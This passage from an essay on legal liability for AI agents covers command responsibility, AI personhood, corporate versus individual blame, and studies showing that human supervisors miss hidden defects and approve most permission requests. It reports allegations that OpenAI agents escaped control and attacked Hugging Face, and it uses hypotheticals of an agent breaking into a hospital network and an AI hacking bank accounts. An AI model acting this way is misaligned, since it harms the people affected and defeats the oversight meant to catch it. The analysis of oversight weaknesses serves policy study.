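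If the verdict stands, a company cannot escape responsibility just because a human was supposed to be watching. That would correct part of what went wrong in the Uber case, where prosecutors charged only the human supervisor. But no Tesla engineer or executive was a defendant, and the case is still in dispute more than seven years after the crash.

### California's case against OpenAI

Both cars had a human driver, but California's suit against OpenAI concerns AI agents that no person was directing. The suit has not yet reached judgment. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Boone reports that OpenAI responded that every major AI lab has identified the same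 problem and that the suit singled out OpenAI.

The number of incidents matters because command responsibility depends heavily on what the superior knew. If the allegation is true, somebody at OpenAI had repeated notice that agents were escaping control, but an outsider may struggle to establish who received which warning. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a state attorney general has this much difficulty getting evidence, a family in another country would have more.

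### Could the agent itself answer?

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. The laws also exclude animals and features of the natural environment, so their sponsors may have been thinking as much about lawsuits on behalf of rivers as about software.

Refusing to treat AI as a person does not settle who is responsible for the harm it causes. A California law in force since January 2026 does more to settle this. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation or foreseeability. The law required no treaty or theory of machine responsibility, and it is probably the closest civilian counterpart to the first part of the responsibility principle.

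There are serious arguments for giving AI systems legal personality. Companies are legal persons without being human, so a legislature could create another artificial person if that were useful. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. With compulsory insurance, this might compensate victims without a long argument over which of several companies was at fault. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that AI systems able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose, and so more reason to cooperate with people.

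The insurance argument does not need legal personality, since a legislature can require the operator to insure the agent, just as it requires drivers to insure cars. Personality would also let an operator limit its losses by registering its agent as a person, giving it a small bank balance and telling the hospital families to sue it. Salib and Goldstein's argument is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how future systems might behave. But a system that can own property and owe damages can bear accountability in at least one legal sense, which the parties to the CCW said could not happen. A state could accept both their position and Salib and Goldstein's argument only if it said that a human must also remain liable.

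### A company in place of a human

In the Air Canada and Tesla cases, companies were held responsible, while the principle calls for human responsibility. How much this difference matters depends on whether the purpose of holding someone responsible is to compensate people or to influence whoever makes the decisions.

Victims seeking compensation are better off suing the company than an employee, because the company usually has more money and they don't have to work out which of hundreds of employees made the mistake. Sometimes no employee made one, because each choice was reasonable but the combination was dangerous. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be responsible in its own right, since it can reach decisions that no single member would have reached. If they are right, insisting that an individual be held responsible could mean that nobody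 answers for a company's worst failures, or that the blame falls on whoever was closest to them.

The first objection to the substitution is that shareholders bear the cost of an award, often years later, when the executives who approved the product may have left. A company can also settle without explaining itself in court, and many earlier lawsuits over Tesla's self-driving features ended without a trial, according to Insurance Journal. A small company may have no money to pay an award, in which case its liability helps nobody. Command responsibility was meant to prevent a similar outcome in war, where a defeated state might pay reparations while the general who tolerated the crimes went unpunished.

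Still, for ordinary accidents the loss seems tolerable. Park's $250 fine would not have consoled anyone whose relative had died. Individual liability matters most when a person with real authority knew of the danger and carried on, because an award against the company may not deter someone who expects to leave before it has to pay. In those cases, a court can order the company to pay and also convict the executive.

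### Both versions at the hospital

Suppose first that the company had no warning about its agent. The families could sue it for negligence. The company would argue that nobody could have predicted this break-in, but Blycha and colleagues point out that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens. On that view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. A court might still find that the company had taken reasonable care. If B were an EU country and the company sold the agent there after 9 December 2026, the families might not have to prove carelessness.

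Prosecutors would be unlikely to hold any individual responsible, because nobody at the company knew enough to deserve a conviction. Copying Article 28 of the Rome Statute into civilian law would not change this, because the AI agent committed no crime for which a superior could answer.

Suppose the agent had broken into two other networks and engineers had reported both incidents to a senior manager. The families would then have a much stronger claim against the company. A manager who read the reports and left the agent running might also be guilty of negligent homicide under existing law. But a prosecutor might find it easier to charge the employee who had set the agent's permissions, just as prosecutors charged Vasquez.

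A legislature could deal with that by adapting Article 28 to cover serious harm by systems under a superior's control, instead of crimes by subordinates. It would then have to choose between the test for civilian superiors and the one for military commanders. Under the civilian test, a manager who read two reports of break-ins and ignored them would be liable, but one who never opened them might not be. Both would be liable under the military test, because a manager who receives two such reports should have known about the break-ins.

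## Experiments and field data on whether a responsible human can supervise AI

People who supervise AI agents from hour to hour often lack both the clear notice and the time to act that a manager has after receiving two written reports of break-ins. They see a stream of permission requests, or finished work that looks right, but the agent may have taken hundreds of steps they did not see.

The responsibility principle assumes that whoever must answer for a decision can understand and influence it. Without that understanding and influence, serious punishment is hard to justify, though Devitt makes an exception for people who kept themselves uninformed.

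That assumption is doubtful for general-purpose agents, because they act quickly, a company can run many at once, and their tasks are open-ended. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by looking at the results, and that developers can't test for every failure beforehand because nobody can list everything a flexible agent might do. Someone therefore has to supervise the agent while it is running. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do this kind of job.

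### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people to miss problems that the machine failed to flag, and to follow its wrong advice even when they have better information.

In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, Skitka tested 80 students, who each kept a simulated aircraft on target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was sometimes wrong.

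Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so an employer would have good reason to install it. But they did worst when the aid failed, which is when someone has to answer for the result. They also underestimated its reliability, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so warning supervisors that a machine makes mistakes may not be enough.

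Students playing a flight simulator have little at stake, and professionals seem to do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work.

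Experts show the bias too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. In 29 others, correct advice led the expert to correct a mistake. The 7% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

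Medical experts can still gain a lot from AI. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, though the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

### Does accountability make people more careful?

If having a stake makes people check more, naming a responsible person might reduce errors. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 with students who again used an automated aid. Students who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds.

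This is the classic result in favour of accountability, but few studies have followed it up. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only one other published study of accountability in people who work with automation. In both studies, a researcher was present as an authority figure, and nobody knew how long the effect would last. Wilkins then had 40 people play a computer simulation alone and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. The two groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures, but not on how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.

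Results from professional work are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing airline-style accountability on pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable performed better, but the researchers made that comparison only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. In a hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single score did.

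This evidence gives only modest support to the model clause for a new instrument, which would have companies name a responsible person in advance. People who expect to explain particular decisions may check them more carefully. Putting someone's name in a register probably does much less, especially if that person has no good information to check.

### Supervising a coding agent

Coding agents are the best-studied case of people supervising current AI, partly because researchers can tell whether the code works. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each. An agent wrote the code, and the participant could read it, run it, change it or question the agent before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks, wrong and visibly failed an automatic check in two, and wrong but passed the check in the other two. The researchers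 had warned everyone that passing did not guarantee correct code.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but found and fixed the hidden defects in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. A signed statement that someone has reviewed an agent's work is therefore weak evidence that the review was good, even if the signer was sincere.

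Time and skill both mattered. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company can't assume that the employees who use agents most are the best at supervising them.

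*Bias in the Loop*, a 2025 experiment on reviewing AI suggestions, found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants who had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and let more mistakes through.

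A visible failure seems to make people more alert, but only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, people supervising an agent that nearly always works may miss most of its hidden defects.

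A much larger experiment tested a simpler kind of supervision, in which an agent asks permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent and, partway through, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

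Like the Mechanical Turk workers, these testers had nothing to lose, because they were working in someone else's test environment. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why an automated check would replace manual approval as the default. Neither point easily explains why testers did worse as the session went on, but they could have learned to expect harmless requests after approving fifty of them.

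### What users do at work

Usage logs record how people supervise AI outside the artificial setting of an experiment. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. About a quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips all permission requests. According to Anthropic's economic researchers, people use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week. Permission requests can require a user to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

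Users also delegate more as they gain experience. An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. By about 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, according to Blockchain News. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

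Experienced users may supervise better, because they stop approving trivial steps and step in when something looks wrong. Or they may have grown complacent and interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. The logs are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they record that someone clicked "approve" but not whether they read the request. A 97% approval rate would be reasonable if 97% of the commands were safe. Interruptions do not show that users caught errors, since people also interrupt when they change their minds. Users may also reject plans for being too slow or too elaborate, so the high rejection rate for plans does not show that they saw any danger.

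Settings also affect the figures. Claude Code originally asked for approval of every action by default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users configuring the product to their preferences. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started with the automated check instead, unless the user had already chosen another default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A lawyer who found few human approvals in later logs could not infer that the user had been careless, because the developer had changed the default.

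These data also come from one company and mostly concern programming. Programmers can read the commands they approve, but an office worker who asks an agent to sort out a supplier's invoices may not be able to. The logs of coding tools are therefore weak evidence of how well such workers would supervise an agent.

### Where the blame goes

Supervisors who miss errors may still take the blame for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a person in this position, a "moral crumple zone", protects the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

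One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But they had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe. Newspapers nevertheless reported the accident mainly as human error.

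Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly to a stall they had time to correct. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. Airbus had recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the parts, but those on this plane had not yet been replaced. Much of the American coverage focused on the pilots.

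The public does not always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the malfunction, and that by the time the public heard of it, months of investigation had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish writes about public perceptions, mostly American, rather than legal liability. A few well-known accidents can't show how often operators are blamed, though the prosecution of the Uber safety driver fits the pattern.

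Experiments on blame complicate the argument. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it hacks bank accounts. In one study they varied who had chosen the goal and who had chosen the method, with just over 50 people reading each version. Participants rated each side's blame from 0 to 100:

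| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

In the middle version, which is close to the hospital example, people blamed the machine more than the nearest human, a moderate difference of about half a standard deviation (0.48). When the researchers added the AI's developer to the story, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but they did not see the AI as less of one.

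This seems to be evidence against Elish, but only while people can assign fault to the machine, which the law does not allow. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving AI, such as a lost dataset or a voice-cloning scam. The jurors could assign fault to the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself, and 36% of them gave the AI some. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it.

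Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or the victim instead of the deploying company in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated the shift. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but even a small shift can matter a great deal, because under the strict American rule of contributory negligence, a victim who bears any fault receives nothing.

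So telling people that a machine cannot bear accountability, which is the first part of the responsibility principle, does not by itself lead them to blame whoever controlled the machine. In the hospital example, jurors might shift the blame to the employee who started the agent, or to the hospital for its weak security. A legal rule would have to specify who is liable for the machine's share of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly liable, so that a victim could collect all the damages owed from any one of them. The victim would still lose the portion of damages that jurors attributed to the victim's own fault.

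### Operator, deploying company or developer

In the experiments, researchers plant defects and so know whether a supervisor missed one, but the supervisor has little to lose. The logs cover users at work, who have more at stake, but nobody knows how many errors they overlooked. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on overseeing AI as either controlled studies with artificial tasks or largely conceptual arguments. Studies of blame show how people judge an accident but not who could have prevented it. Legislators would most like to know whether threatening a named person with a legal penalty would prevent accidents with agents, and none of the experiments above tests this.

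The evidence on supervision consistently suggests that people notice visible failures but do worse with hidden ones, long series of requests and systems that are usually right. It would be fair to hold operators responsible for the task they gave an agent, the access they allowed it and any obvious warning they ignored. An operator who switched off warnings to avoid seeing them would also fall under Devitt's exception. Blaming someone for missing one bad command among hundreds is much harder to justify.

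The deploying company decides how many agents each person supervises, how much time they have and whether they know enough to judge the work. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to organisations and technical design as well as to users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. An individual operator controls few of these things. If a company tells one employee to watch twenty agents, the case for holding the company and whoever approved the arrangement responsible is much stronger than the case against the employee.

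Developers design the interface, choose the default settings, and have the best data on how often users miss errors. A developer that knows its users rarely reject dangerous commands should not be able to rely on their approval as its main safeguard. A developer is less responsible if a customer has ignored clear instructions or removed protections. The developer of a model that anyone can download may never see how people use it.

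Suppose the agent in the hospital example had asked an employee for permission before the fatal command, and that this was the sixtieth request of the day. An employee who behaved like Anthropic's testers would have had about a 5% chance of refusing. A prosecutor could still name the person who approved the command, but the defence could reply that nearly everyone in that position would have done the same. That defence would not help the managers who had chosen to rely on approval from someone who had already handled dozens of requests that day.
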